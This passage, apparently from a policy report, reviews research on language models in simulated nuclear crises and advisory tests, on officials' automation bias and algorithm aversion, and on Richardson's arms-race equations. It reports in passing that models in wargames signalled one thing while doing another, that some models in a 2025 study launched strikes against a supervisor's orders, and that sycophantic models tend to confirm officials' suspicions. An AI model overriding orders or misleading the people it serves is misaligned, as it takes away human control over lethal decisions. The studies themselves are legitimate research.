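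Every arms-control prompt also contained an added sentence that could sway the answer. In the published example, Russia is considering a ban on nuclear tests, and the added sentence is a warning that the ban might give rivals an advantage. The researchers did not run the scenarios without such sentences. The scenarios about building nuclear weapons have the same problem. Every model advised against building them at least 99 per cent of the time, but in the published example, officials have just pointed out that building a bomb would violate the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

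### Payne's simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), models played national leaders instead of advising them. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games against one another and against copies of themselves. They led two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One had better technology and more warheads, and the other had a much larger army.

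On each turn, a model assessed the situation and its rival, forecast the rival's next move, and then chose a public signal and an action. The signal and the action did not have to match. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 actions that ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The models saw descriptions of the actions but not the scores, between −95 and 1,000, that Payne had given them. If a model chose a nuclear-level action, the program sometimes simulated an accident that made the action more extreme, and told only the side that had chosen it.

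At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. That figure overstates how readily the models used them, because each game gave both sides many chances to do so. By Payne's counts, nuclear use made up at most about one move in nine. All-out nuclear war happened three times, once because Gemini chose it and twice because accidents escalated a lesser nuclear move by GPT-5.2. Opponents de-escalated after only about a quarter of nuclear threats and strikes.

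Escalation depended heavily on which models were playing. In the same crisis over an alliance, Claude and Gemini threatened strategic nuclear attack within a 16-turn game, while two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns and went no further than announcing that they were considering nuclear weapons.

#### Deadlines

Nine games were open-ended, with only a 40-turn limit, and twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against other models but won six of its eight games with deadlines. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. On the last turn of a contest over mineral deposits, it wrote that there was "no future turn to recover", launched a limited nuclear strike and won. Claude won all six of its open-ended games against other models but only two of six with deadlines.

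Luck is an unlikely explanation for GPT-5.2's record. If deadlines had made no difference, there would have been only about a 3 per cent chance of all six of its wins falling in the deadline games. But those games also had more frightening scenarios. According to one briefing, success required "decisive nuclear action" before the enemy could finish its preparations, and according to another, the nation faced annihilation and "all options must be considered". A model that used nuclear weapons in those games was therefore partly doing what its briefing suggested.

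Payne accepts that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios. But he reports that in earlier rounds, when the program did not enforce the deadline, GPT-5.2 held back even in a scenario with instructions to strike first, which supports his view that time pressure mattered. A better test would run every crisis both with and without a deadline. If the effect is real, it might also occur when an official tells an AI adviser that the president needs an answer tonight, but Payne's experiment did not test advice.

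#### No concessions

Eight of the 30 actions were concessions, from a symbolic gesture of restraint to surrender. No model chose any of them, even when it was losing badly. The mildest action any model took, returning its forces to their pre-crisis positions, accounted for 7 per cent of moves. Payne finds this "somewhat alarming". He suggests that training may make it hard for models to give in, or that they may treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation.

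The rules of the game are a simpler explanation. On each turn, the side that took the more forceful action generally gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. Making a concession therefore generally meant losing territory, and the scoring did not reward a peaceful settlement. Several briefings also warned that backing down would cause allies to defect or encourage new challengers. In Jervis's terms, Payne had built the deterrence model into the game. The results do not show whether the models would make concessions to a rival that was merely frightened, in a game where concessions could calm it.

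#### Misjudged opponents

Payne's models had to forecast what their rivals would do, so his games come closer than the benchmarks to testing threat assessment. Claude's forecasts were off by an average of 85 points on the hidden scale, GPT-5.2's by 97 and Gemini's by 149. GPT-5.2 underestimated its opponents' aggression by an average of 43 points, while Gemini overestimated it by 55. Claude's forecasts had almost no overall bias.

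These averages are hard to interpret because the scale is uneven. The conventional actions are crowded between 3 and 100, while neighbouring nuclear actions are 50 to 150 points apart. Payne counted a forecast as accurate if it was within 50 points, so a model that expected a formal protest would have been counted as accurate even if its rival had sent troops across the border.

The worst mistakes came when an opponent changed its behaviour. GPT-5.2 often threatened more than it carried out, and its opponents came to discount its threats. In one game, with one turn left before the deadline, Claude was far ahead and wrote that GPT-5.2's failure to carry out a nuclear threat suggested "their resolve may be cracking". Claude expected nothing worse than a nuclear demonstration, but GPT-5.2 threatened a strategic nuclear attack and won. In another game, Gemini warned that GPT-5.2's "crying wolf"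 might be hiding preparations for a real strike, but just before all-out nuclear war it still forecast only a threat.

GPT-5.2 also misread Claude when it repeatedly went further than it had announced. GPT-5.2 attributed this to "poor self-calibration", but Claude was often doing it deliberately. Payne calls this projection, because GPT-5.2 valued consistency and apparently assumed its opponent did too. American officials made the same mistake about Soviet leaders in the 1960s.

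A better example of judgement comes from a game in which the briefing reported that the enemy was about to launch a massive nuclear attack. Claude noted that confidence in the intelligence was only "moderate with significant gaps" and that acting on a false report could cause the very war it was trying to prevent. It began by returning its forces to their original positions, and eventually won. In another game with the same briefing, Gemini chose all-out nuclear war on turn 4. Few of these tests give a model any reason to question the threat assessment, as Claude did here.

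### Simple changes that reduce escalation

Elbaum and Panter (2025) argue in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature, because users can make the models less aggressive without any technical skill. They reran Rivera and colleagues' 14-day game with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training, running each version ten times and scoring each country's actions for escalation.

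| Change | Average escalation score |
|---|---|
| None | 6.4 |
| Lower the temperature from 1 to 0.5 | 4.0 |
| Lower the temperature from 1 to 0.01 | 3.3 |
| Have the model first write about balancing its aims against the risk of a bad reaction | 4.6 |
| Have the model first write about ways to de-escalate | 2.8 |

When the model had to write about de-escalation first, it stopped taking nuclear actions. Adding a 50-word summary of research on escalation reduced the average score by only 8 per cent.

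These effects are large for such small changes, but Elbaum and Panter did not measure whether the countries achieved their aims, so a country that gave in to every demand would score very well on escalation. Asking a model to think about de-escalation also steers it towards recommending de-escalation, and an official who wanted aggressive advice could presumably steer it the other way with a different sentence.

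Lowering the temperature makes a model choose its most likely answer more often, without suggesting what that answer should be. In this game, the most likely answer was evidently fairly mild. A model whose most likely answer was a nuclear threat might become more aggressive at a low temperature. The 2026 benchmark also gives reason for caution, because Gemini, its most consistent model in crises, recommended nuclear use most often.

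### How closely the tests resemble real advice

GPT-5.2 took part in three of these experiments, with wildly different results.

| Experiment | GPT-5.2's task | How often it chose nuclear use |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear benchmark | Advise a state by choosing one of five responses | Fewer than 1 in 10,000 answers |
| Simulated crises, no deadline | Lead a state for up to 40 turns | 17% of games |
| Simulated crises, with a deadline | Lead a state for up to 12 to 20 turns | Every game |
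| Language experiment | Respond to scenarios in which it could launch | 93–100% of runs |

The percentages are not directly comparable, because a game contains many decisions and a benchmark answer contains only one. But they differ so much that no single test can establish how likely a model is to use nuclear weapons. An agency would have to test its own system with the instructions and documents its staff use.

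Leading a country also differs from advising one. Payne's models were trying to win, and the program carried out whatever they chose. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a 2025 study of 12 models in which some launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders. That is a serious concern for a system that can launch weapons, but an adviser can only recommend a strike to an official, who may reject it.

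Multiple-choice tests make it easy to compare thousands of answers and to change one detail at a time, but they leave out much of what a good adviser might suggest, such as consulting allies, sending a private message or asking for more information. When Jensen and colleagues offered "None of the above", the models chose it in 19 per cent of the escalation answers and 39 per cent of the others. Two reviewers compared the 40 alternatives the models proposed with the models' earlier answers. In 28 cases, at least one reviewer thought the alternative matched what the model had most often recommended before. Of the other 12, eight were more restrained or cooperative and four were more forceful. Fixed options may therefore make models look slightly more forceful than they would be in open-ended advice, although the check covered only 136 answers.

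There is also little human data to compare the models with. Jensen and colleagues collected no answers from human experts, partly because experts disagree so much that they would have needed a large group. Without human answers, nobody can tell whether a nuclear-option rate of 23 per cent is high. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with human results in four simulations based on real crises. The models' choices were similar to people's in the early rounds and then diverged. Their justifications were mostly about stability and cooperation, with little reasoning about an adversary. An adviser that reasons this way might miss a real aggressor. Payne's models, by contrast, wrote constantly about bluffs and weakness, which is further evidence that results depend heavily on the set-up.

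Most of the tested models are no longer the newest, and even models from the same family can behave very differently. In the 2025 benchmark, the smaller of two Llama 3.1 models recommended force much more often than the larger one. The results are therefore a poor guide to whatever model an agency installs next, which could recommend force more or less often than those tested.

### Recommended actions and threat assessments

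A forceful recommendation can be the right one. In the scenario, Chinese strikes have destroyed half of the United States' nuclear weapons. A nuclear threat might save the rest, or it might provoke a nuclear attack. The right choice depends on what China's leaders intend, which is not given in the scenario.

A recommended action is also a poor measure of a model's estimate of the threat. In the earlier example of the strait, where the threshold for firmness was 20 per cent, a model that put the probability of an aggressive State B at 25 per cent would give the same advice as one that put it at 90 per cent. A third model might also put the probability at 25 per cent but give more weight to the risk of provoking B, so that its threshold is 50 per cent and it recommends concessions. A benchmark that recorded only the recommendations would group the first model with the second, whose estimate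 is very different, rather than with the third, whose estimate is the same.

The probability itself matters to a government planning its forces over several years, because it affects how many missiles to buy and how much to spend on other things.

Most of the tests also give the model much of the threat assessment. The scenario describes what the rival has done and may add that analysts consider it a danger to the nation's survival. The model does not have to do the intelligence analyst's work of figuring out whether a photograph is out of date, whether two reports come from the same source, or what launchers on a coast are for.

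Payne's forecasts are the main exception, because each could be checked against the opponent's next move. But the opponents were other language models, and the forecasts covered only the next turn. A model that can predict another model's next move in a game may still be unable to tell from satellite images and speeches whether a real government is preparing for war.

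## How officials use and misuse AI advice

Officials can trust a model's advice too much, an error called *automation bias*. This could lead a government to arm against an attack that the model has wrongly predicted. Officials can also show *algorithm aversion*, which means rejecting a model's advice more than its accuracy warrants. They might then dismiss a correct warning, or a correct assessment that a rival is acting only out of fear.

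| | The official follows the advice | The official rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| The advice is correct | Correct use | Algorithm aversion, if it happens too often |
| The advice is incorrect | Automation bias, if it happens too often | Correct rejection |

Officials are biased toward AI advice when they follow it despite having good reason to doubt it. Whether they follow it too often depends on what they could have worked out alone. An official who cannot check the evidence, and whose AI adviser is right nine times in ten, should usually follow the advice. An official who does so will be wrong one time in ten without being biased.

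People can trust automated systems too much or too little, and both errors have contributed to deaths. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes two accidents with Patriot missiles in 2003 that killed three people. The system's software for telling friendly aircraft from enemy missiles had failed, and its operators normally relied on the automatic settings. Kahn and colleagues give an example of too little trust. In 1988, the combat computer on the American warship USS Vincennes correctly identified an approaching aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew rejected the identification and shot the plane down.

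Kahn and colleagues assume that a person with a lot of automation bias must have little algorithm aversion. This holds for people who trust or distrust machines in general. But an official who already expects an attack might believe every alarming report from a model and dismiss every reassuring one, and so show both biases toward the same system.

### Identifying aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants used the wings and tail of a pictured aircraft to decide whether it belonged to their own country or an enemy. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten more with part of the aircraft hidden and 7 or 10 seconds to look. In most of these rounds, they gave an answer, received a recommendation and could then change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI algorithm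 or a human analyst, whether it was described as extensively tested or still in testing, and whether its advice was right.

Participants changed their answers 23 per cent of the time. Their response to AI advice depended partly on their background in AI, which Horowitz and Kahn measured by combining knowledge, familiarity and experience. The chance of switching after AI advice was 20 per cent for people with the least background, 25 per cent for those with some, and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute this to overconfidence among beginners, who know enough about AI to be impressed by it but don't yet understand its limits.

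Switching answers after AI advice is weaker evidence of automation bias than it looks, because switching is often sensible. Participants got an average of only 53 per cent of the practice rounds right, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing, and someone who is guessing has little to lose by taking advice. People who got every practice round right later switched after AI advice 18 per cent of the time, compared with more than 25 per cent for people who got none right.

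There is better evidence that knowing about AI helps people choose which advice to take. Horowitz and Kahn counted how often participants who had done badly during practice switched from a wrong answer to a right one or the reverse. About half of these switches were improvements among those with the least AI background, compared with nearly 70 per cent among those with the most.

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. The cadets changed their answers about half as often as 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

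| Adviser | Cadets who switched (%) | Public who switched (%) |
|---|---|---|
| AI algorithm | 6.5 | 12.1 |
| Human analyst | 6.1 | 11.1 |
| Said to be extensively tested | 8.5 | 11.7 |
| Said to be still in testing | 4.6 | 11.4 |

(Kahn and colleagues also give overall rates about twice as high, 14 per cent for cadets and 23 for the public, without explaining the difference. The cadets switched less on either count.)

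The cadets paid attention to whether the adviser had been tested and hardly any to whether it was a machine. An army would probably want its officers to behave this way. But the researchers had set the accuracy of the advice at random, so the "extensively tested" adviser was right no more often than the other one. The cadets were responding to a claim about testing that they could not check, and a supplier could make the same claim about a poor system.

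The cadets were also better at resisting bad advice. In the easier rounds, where a careful look at the picture was enough to find the right answer, they switched to the AI's wrong answer about 8 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for the public. These figures adjust for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education may be the reason, but acknowledge they can't prove it. The members of the public took the test in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, and came from nine countries. The cadets were all Americans who had volunteered for a little course credit. Any of these differences might explain part of the gap.

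Kahn and colleagues also report algorithm aversion in about 45 per cent of trials in both groups, which would make it far more common than automation bias. This figure is probably much too high. The number of trials they analysed is close to the total number of easier rounds with AI advice, so they seem to have included rounds in which the participant's first answer already matched the advice. A cadet who recognised the aircraft, saw that the AI agreed and kept the same answer would then count as averse to algorithms.

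### Approving strikes

The strongest evidence of aversion comes from soldiers deciding whether to approve strikes. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), an article in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, reports two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, using a close replica of a real targeting system. Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, describes what appears to be the same research, which he did with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. Participants were more willing to approve a strike based on information from human intelligence officers than from the AI system, especially if the strike would do a lot of harm to civilians. The gap disappeared when participants were given more detailed information. The researchers found no automation bias.

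Legal scholars often assume that soldiers will approve a targeting system's recommendations without question, and Shereshevsky objects that the scholars usually offer no evidence for this. His experiments are good evidence against such a general rule, but weaker evidence that the soldiers were making a mistake. Rejecting a recommendation that would kill civilians may be good judgement if nobody knows how accurate the system is. A reader of Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), which publicised the research, also wondered whether the personnel had behaved differently because researchers were studying them.

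Officers who distrust an AI system may still act on its advice often if it produces enough recommendations. Shereshevsky imagines a human team that finds 100 lawful targets in a year and an AI system that finds 50 a day, or about 18,000 a year. If officers approved 90 per cent of the human team's targets and only 10 per cent of the machine's, they would still approve about 20 times as many of the machine's. Similarly, an official who dismissed nine out of ten of an AI system's warnings about a rival might still end up more alarmed than one who received a single warning a month from a trusted analyst.

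People sometimes ignore AI advice. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues showed 81 trainee officers in Australia short films in which a stranger approached friendly troops. The trainees had to decide whether to shoot. Some films carried labels like those from object-recognition software, and some of the labels were wrong. Neither correct nor incorrect labels had a statistically significant effect on the trainees' decisions.

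The trainees had room to improve. In one set of films, the stranger carried either a rifle or a camera, and the estimates imply that trainees decided correctly in roughly nine out of ten rifle scenes but only about three out of ten camera scenes. They apparently shot strangers who were holding cameras, and a correct label did not reliably prevent this. Dobos and colleagues had warned them that the labels might be wrong, which may have led them to ignore the labels altogether. With only 81 participants, the experiment could also have missed a modest effect.

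### Senior officers and crisis professionals

All of these participants were doing junior work or starting their careers. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, the group from which future US generals and admirals come. In October 2023 he asked them to imagine a large war in which the US Army used a new AI technology. Each officer read nine versions of the scenario, which differed in the technology's purpose, accuracy, degree of human control, effect on casualties and other features, and rated how much they trusted the technology in each. Lushenko converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1.

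Officers' average trust was 0.70 for the most accurate systems and 0.59 for the least accurate. One officer wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is." Average trust was 0.68 when humans and machines shared control and 0.59 when the machine was fully autonomous. Civilian deaths had the largest effect, lowering trust to 0.47 when they were highest. Whether China or Russia had adopted the technology made no clear difference, so the survey gives little support to the idea that fear of a rival's AI makes officers trust their own.

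Officers may not treat advice the way their stated trust suggests. They were also rating a technology whose results they already knew, including how many civilians it had killed, whereas an official reading a threat assessment has to decide whether to trust it before learning how things turn out. Still, the officers trusted AI more for collecting intelligence (0.68) than for carrying out strikes, so their caution about AI that kills may not extend to AI that helps judge who is dangerous.

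Christopher Whyte of Virginia Commonwealth University ran two large crisis simulations with military and policy professionals. Participants had no AI, an AI that supported decisions, or an AI with authority to decide. According to the VCU Wilder School, participants hesitated, felt less certain and asked for more intelligence when the AI was in charge. When it was only a tactical aid, they behaved much as people do in a crisis without AI.

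An earlier simulation tested how almost 700 emergency-management and security professionals in America and Europe responded to a foreign government interfering in an election. The government used either human hackers, hackers assisted by AI, or an AI that directed the whole operation. The VCU Wilder School reports that most participants who faced the AI-directed attack became more hesitant and doubted their training, but a small group who believed AI would eventually replace their profession took reckless risks. Experience and education steadied participants against the AI-assisted hackers but made no difference against the AI-directed attack. The simulation tested reactions to a threat rather than to advice, but it suggests that some people can react in the opposite way to the average without this showing in the overall result.

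### Why the results differ

The experiments' results differ partly because they measured different things. Horowitz and Kahn counted changed answers, Shereshevsky and his colleagues compared approval rates for human and machine advice, and Dobos and colleagues counted correct decisions. The results are less contradictory than the labels "bias" and "aversion" suggest. In the aircraft test, for example, young members of the public followed the AI only slightly more often than they followed the human analyst, and the difference was not statistically significant.

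The stakes probably matter too. A wrong answer in an aircraft quiz harms nobody, even if the planes are imagined to be hostile, while the Israeli personnel were thinking about civilians near a target. Officials would probably be at least as cautious about an AI that recommended a nuclear threat. They might be less cautious about an AI's assessment that a rival's exercises are "consistent with preparations for an attack", because they don't have to act on it yet.

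People also rely on a machine more when they can see less for themselves. Dobos and colleagues think their trainees ignored the labels because they trusted their own eyes. In the aircraft test, people switched about three percentage points more often in the harder rounds, where more of the aircraft was hidden. Officials can't observe a foreign leader's intentions directly, so they might rely on AI much more than people did in any of these experiments.

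In the aircraft test, participants also gave their own answer before they received advice. Officials often won't do this, and neither will an analyst who starts from an AI draft of the key judgments. The test may therefore understate automation bias in an agency where people see the AI's advice before they form their own judgment.

### Judging intentions

When participants in an experiment judge whether an aircraft is friendly or hostile, a researcher can tell them the correct answer within seconds. No one can so quickly check an AI model's judgement that a rival will attack within five years. If the attack doesn't come, the model may have been wrong, or the government's response may have deterred the rival. Officials who use such a model for years might therefore become more familiar with it without learning how far to trust it.

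The aircraft test also recorded only whether people changed their minds, so it would show no effect from advice that confirmed an official's suspicion, even if that advice turned a tentative suspicion into a firm one. This is a serious gap because sycophantic models tend to give such advice. In the earlier example of the strait, raising the estimated chance that the rival was hostile from 15 to 25 per cent was enough to reverse the policy, even though the official could still think the rival was probably peaceful.

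Explanations are another difference. More detailed information removed the Israeli personnel's reluctance to act on AI advice. The details may have helped them tell good recommendations from bad ones, or may only have made the system seem more trustworthy. Kahn and colleagues point to research suggesting that simplistic or hard-to-follow explanations can encourage misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. A language model can supply a fluent explanation for almost any conclusion. The reluctance researchers found towards a terse targeting system might shrink considerably if the system could write like a good analyst and answer questions.

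Some evidence suggests that conversation with a chatbot changes decisions. Chatbot users in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment moved closer together, so people take in arguments from a language model, even a flattering one. But the participants were deciding for themselves about matters such as investments, with no secret evidence and no adversary trying to deceive them. None of the experiments described here gave senior officials a fluent language model and asked them to judge a rival's intentions.

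Making the adviser more accurate would not remove the problem. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people make more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate machine than with one whose accuracy varies, presumably because they stop checking. Suppose one model is wrong in 20 per cent of its assessments and officials catch half of the errors, while a better model is wrong in 5 per cent and officials catch only a tenth. With the better model, officials accept fewer false assessments, 4.5 per cent instead of 10, but they miss nine in ten of its errors. This is clearly a good trade for routine reports, but it might not be for a rare false warning of war.

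### AI advice in a meeting

Ministers and their advisers usually decide questions of war and armament together. *How AI Might Affect Decisionmaking in a National Security Crisis* (Chivvis and Kavanagh, 2024) describes a workshop at the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, where experts on technology and the region worked through an imaginary Chinese blockade of Taiwan. The organisers offered them a hypothetical AI assistant that could propose military actions and explain the likely consequences. The workshop had no comparison group and used no real AI system, so its results are ideas about what might happen rather than measurements.

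The participants expected AI to slow decisions down in some ways. The assistant gave them another source of advice to assess, and as soon as they heard about it, they wanted to know how it worked, why it recommended what it did, and how its advice compared with that of the human experts in the room. They also considered a fake video of Chinese forces arresting Taiwan's president. Even if officials suspected the video was false, they would have to spend time checking it, and public anger might limit their choices before they finished.

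In a crisis, a slower decision can leave a government reacting to its rival, but in an arms race the delay usually does much less harm. A government deciding whether to buy missiles over the next five years has time to spend a week asking where an estimate came from, and Eisenhower's questions about the bomber gap were worth the time they took.

Workshop participants made opposite predictions about how AI would affect *groupthink*, the tendency of a close group to settle on one view and stop questioning it. An AI could argue against the group's preferred plan or list options that nobody had raised, which could be especially useful when the person with doubts is junior. But if the group thinks the AI knows everything, its members may be reluctant to contradict it and may all converge on its view. One expert compared having an AI in the meeting to having Henry Kissinger, the formidable former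 secretary of state, at the table.

Which of these happens may depend on when people consult the AI. Suppose five advisers each have a 70 per cent chance of judging correctly whether a rival plans to attack, and the two possibilities seem equally likely beforehand. If they work independently and all agree, the president can be almost 99 per cent confident that they are right. If all five asked the same model the night before and adopted its answer, and the model is also right 70 per cent of the time, the president should be only 70 per cent confident. The president could not tell these cases apart just by seeing the advisers agree. The American agencies' agreement during the missile gap was also weak evidence because their judgments were not independent. If officials consult the AI openly in the meeting, the president can at least count its opinion only once.

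AI could also change which agency has the most influence. Chivvis and Kavanagh argue that a system will reflect the assumptions of the organisation that develops it, and that the best-funded organisations will probably have the best systems. In Washington this favours the Pentagon over the State Department. Diplomats might have to argue against a military assessment with a weaker tool, or use the Pentagon's own system to check the Pentagon's conclusions. RAND's analysts were in a similar position because they had only the Air Force's figures.

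That argument is less convincing if every department can rent much the same commercial models. Whoever controls the secret data and decides what goes into the shared system would then have the advantage. The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies would still be ahead, but a president could narrow the gap by giving diplomats access to the same evidence. That is easier than building a rival AI for them.

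Once the workshop's participants heard that Beijing had handed some decisions to an AI, they also struggled to tell whether an aggressive Chinese move was deliberate or a malfunction. Chivvis and Kavanagh expect officials to assume that such a move was deliberate. They cite an experiment by Michael Horowitz and Erik Lin-Greenberg in which people were more willing to retaliate when an AI-enabled weapon accidentally killed Americans than when the accident involved only a human operator.

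CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* is more reassuring. In two crisis games in 2023, 29 players with at least ten years' experience in national security faced a nuclear-armed rival. One group knew how far the rival relied on AI and the other did not. In the opening round, both groups chose similar mixes of diplomatic, economic and military responses, and the group that did not know put more effort into talking to the rival. But games with 29 players could easily have missed a real difference, and these tested what players knew about a rival's AI, not how they used their own.

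## How a false estimate grows between two rivals

If officials accept an inflated estimate of a threat and their government buys missiles because of it, the rival's analysts will count those missiles. The damage from the original mistake then depends on how strongly each side reacts to the other.

### Richardson's equations

Lewis Fry Richardson, a British physicist and Quaker, tried to describe this process mathematically. He began while serving in an ambulance unit during the First World War. According to Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, his two equations have shaped how most later analysts think about arms races:

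dx/dt = *ky* − *ax* + *g*

dy/dt = *lx* − *by* + *h*

Here *x* and *y* are the levels of arms of State A and State B, and dx/dt and dy/dt are the rates at which those levels change. The coefficient *k* measures how strongly A reacts to B's arms, and *l* how strongly B reacts to A's. The coefficients *a* and *b* measure "fatigue", which is how much the expense of a state's existing arms discourages it from buying more. The constants *g* and *h* are "grievances", which cover every reason to arm that doesn't depend on the size of the rival's forces, such as an old border quarrel.

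As an example, let *a* and *b* be 1, *k* and *l* be 0.9, and *g* and *h* be 1. If the two states have equal arms and neither is adding to them, then *x* = 0.9*x* + 1, so each has 10 units. Nine of those units are a response to the rival's ten, and the tenth comes from the grievance.

Suppose A overestimates B's arms by a fraction *e*. A then reacts to (1 + *e*)*y* instead of *y*, so its equation becomes dx/dt = *k*(1 + *e*)*y* − *ax* + *g*. If B makes the same error about A, each side settles at 1/(1 − 0.9(1 + *e*)) units. In the table, both states start at 10 units and time is in years.

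| Overestimate | Arms after ten years | Final level |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 each | 10 each |
| 5% by both states | 13 each | 18 each |
| 10% by both states | 19 each | 100 each |
| 12% by both states | 21 each | No stable level |
| 10% by A alone | A 14, B 13 | A 18, B 17 |

A small error in estimating a rival's arms can have a large effect when each response leads to another. As an illustration, with numbers chosen to make the arithmetic easy, suppose each side adds 0.9 units for every unit it thinks the other has added. If both estimate accurately, one extra unit on A's side leads B to add 0.9, which leads A to add 0.81, and so on, for a total of 10 units including the first. If both overestimate by 10 per cent, each addition is 99 per cent as large as the one before, and the total is 100. If they overestimate by more than about 11 per cent, each addition is larger than the last and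 the total has no limit.

Passing that point would be hard to notice at the time. After ten years, the race that will eventually stop at 100 units and the race that will never stop are only about two or three units apart, so an analyst watching the two defence budgets would have trouble telling which race it was.

When only A is mistaken, B still ends up with 17 units instead of 10, because B's analysts correctly count the weapons that A's mistake led it to buy. If A's analysts then look back, they will see that B increased its forces by about 70 per cent, and they may well conclude that their original alarm was justified.

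The kind of error matters as well as its size. Suppose each state always counts one unit that doesn't exist, such as an imaginary missile brigade. At the start this is also a 10 per cent overestimate, but both states settle at 19 units rather than 100, because the error stays the same size as the forces grow. A habit of overstating every new sighting by 10 per cent would do much more harm, and a bias built into an AI adviser could easily take this form.

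The result also depends on how strongly the states react. If *k* and *l* were 0.5 instead of 0.9, a 10 per cent overestimate on both sides would raise the final level only from 2 units to 2.2.

### Weaknesses of the model

Smith reports that most surveys of the research find only limited evidence that real arms races follow stable relationships like those in these equations. India and Pakistan were among the better cases. Their military spending between 1962 and 1997 gave some evidence of a steady pattern of action and reaction, but the pattern seems to have broken down at about the time both countries became openly nuclear powers.

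Military spending that fits Richardson's equations is only weak evidence of an arms race. Richardson tested the equations on the two European alliances from 1908 to 1914, whose spending grew exponentially, as it would in an unstable race. But spending can also grow exponentially because each country has a powerful arms industry, or because both countries fear a third. The results also depend heavily on how researchers measure military spending, so someone determined to find an arms race can keep changing the measure until one appears.

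Podvig found that the Soviet build-up owed more to the inertia of the arms industry than to American actions, which is a problem for the worked example. If B doesn't react to A, A's 10 per cent error raises A's own arms by about 5 per cent and leaves B's unchanged. A wastes some money, but there is no spiral. Adding countries can make matters worse, since three states may have an unstable arms race even when any two of them alone would have a stable one.

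The model does not include the decision to go to war. According to Diehl's *What Richardson Got Right (and Wrong) About Arms Races and War*, Richardson found that historians mentioned arms races in connection with only 10 of the 84 wars between 1820 and 1929. Researchers now broadly agree that arms races are dangerous in some circumstances, but they still dispute whether arms races cause wars or are a symptom of the hostility that does.

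For the same reason, underestimating a rival looks harmless in the model. If both states underestimate each other by 10 per cent, they settle at about 5 units each and save a lot of money. The model doesn't include an aggressive state that attacks because its neighbour has too few weapons. Richardson's equations describe Jervis's spiral model but not his deterrence model.

The equations can cover errors about intentions, however. Diehl notes that Richardson thought of *x* and *y* as threats and regarded military spending as an imperfect measure of them. An analyst who counts B's launchers correctly but exaggerates B's hostility therefore makes much the same error as one who miscounts the launchers.

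Richardson said his equations described "what people would do if they did not stop to think". Leaders sometimes do stop to think, as Eisenhower did over the bomber gap.

### Faster assessments

Richardson devised his model for an era when arms races took years, according to *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries* (2026). That paper adds time lags to the equations because states receive weapons some time after deciding to acquire them. An advisory AI system could shorten the time analysts spend reading evidence and writing assessments, but legislatures and shipyards would take as long as before.

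If both states in the worked example did everything ten times as fast, they would settle at the same levels but get there sooner. With a 10 per cent overestimate on both sides, each would go from 10 units to almost 19 in one year instead of ten. That would leave much less time to find the mistake, and the American agencies needed nearly four years to correct the missile gap estimate.

Faster analysis could also help a government find a mistake sooner, depending on where the new evidence comes from. Satellite photographs of empty launch sites would correct an overestimate, and processing them overnight would correct it sooner. But if the new evidence is mostly B's reaction to A's last purchase, frequent reassessment may just keep appearing to confirm the overestimate.

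The danger is more obvious in military decisions that take only hours. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger now at the Center for a New American Security, told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez in October 2025 that armed forces might enter "an arms race in speed". He compared the result to a flash crash, in which trading programs react to one another so quickly that a stock market collapses before anyone can intervene. Exchanges have circuit breakers that halt trading, but Scharre could think of no good equivalent in war.

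Scharre was describing combat between automated weapons, which he expects to take decades to arrive. But governments also change the readiness of their bombers and missiles within hours, usually on advice. During Able Archer in 1983, American intelligence had noticed only part of the Soviet alert when Perroots advised against raising American readiness. If an AI system had reported the full alert at once, that advice might have been much harder to give, and the crisis could have become worse.

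*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* objects that such predictions rest on strong pessimistic assumptions about how states will respond to uncertainty. Leaders who understand the risks of AI might become more careful about where they use it, especially for early warning. Evidence for either view is at best beginning to appear.

### Similar models on both sides

Errors by two rivals can offset each other. If A overestimates B by 10 per cent while B underestimates A by 10 per cent, they settle at about 10 and 9 units in the worked example, close to where accurate estimates would have put them. If both overestimate by 10 per cent, they settle at 100. Some mistakes will cancel out when each state makes them independently, but not when both states rely on AI advisers with the same tendency to alarm. The error would then be correlated between enemies, whereas the missile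 gap was a correlated error among agencies of one government.

Models from different companies sometimes shift in the same direction. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) put eight models through a simulated crisis over the sovereignty of Greenland. All eight escalated more when the researchers framed the crisis around coercion. Two governments with different suppliers might therefore get similar advice if their officials describe a dispute in the same threatening terms. A state facing coercion may have good reason to be firmer, so the shift isn't necessarily a fault in the models. The models were also choosing actions, so the result is weak evidence of how they would estimate a rival's forces.

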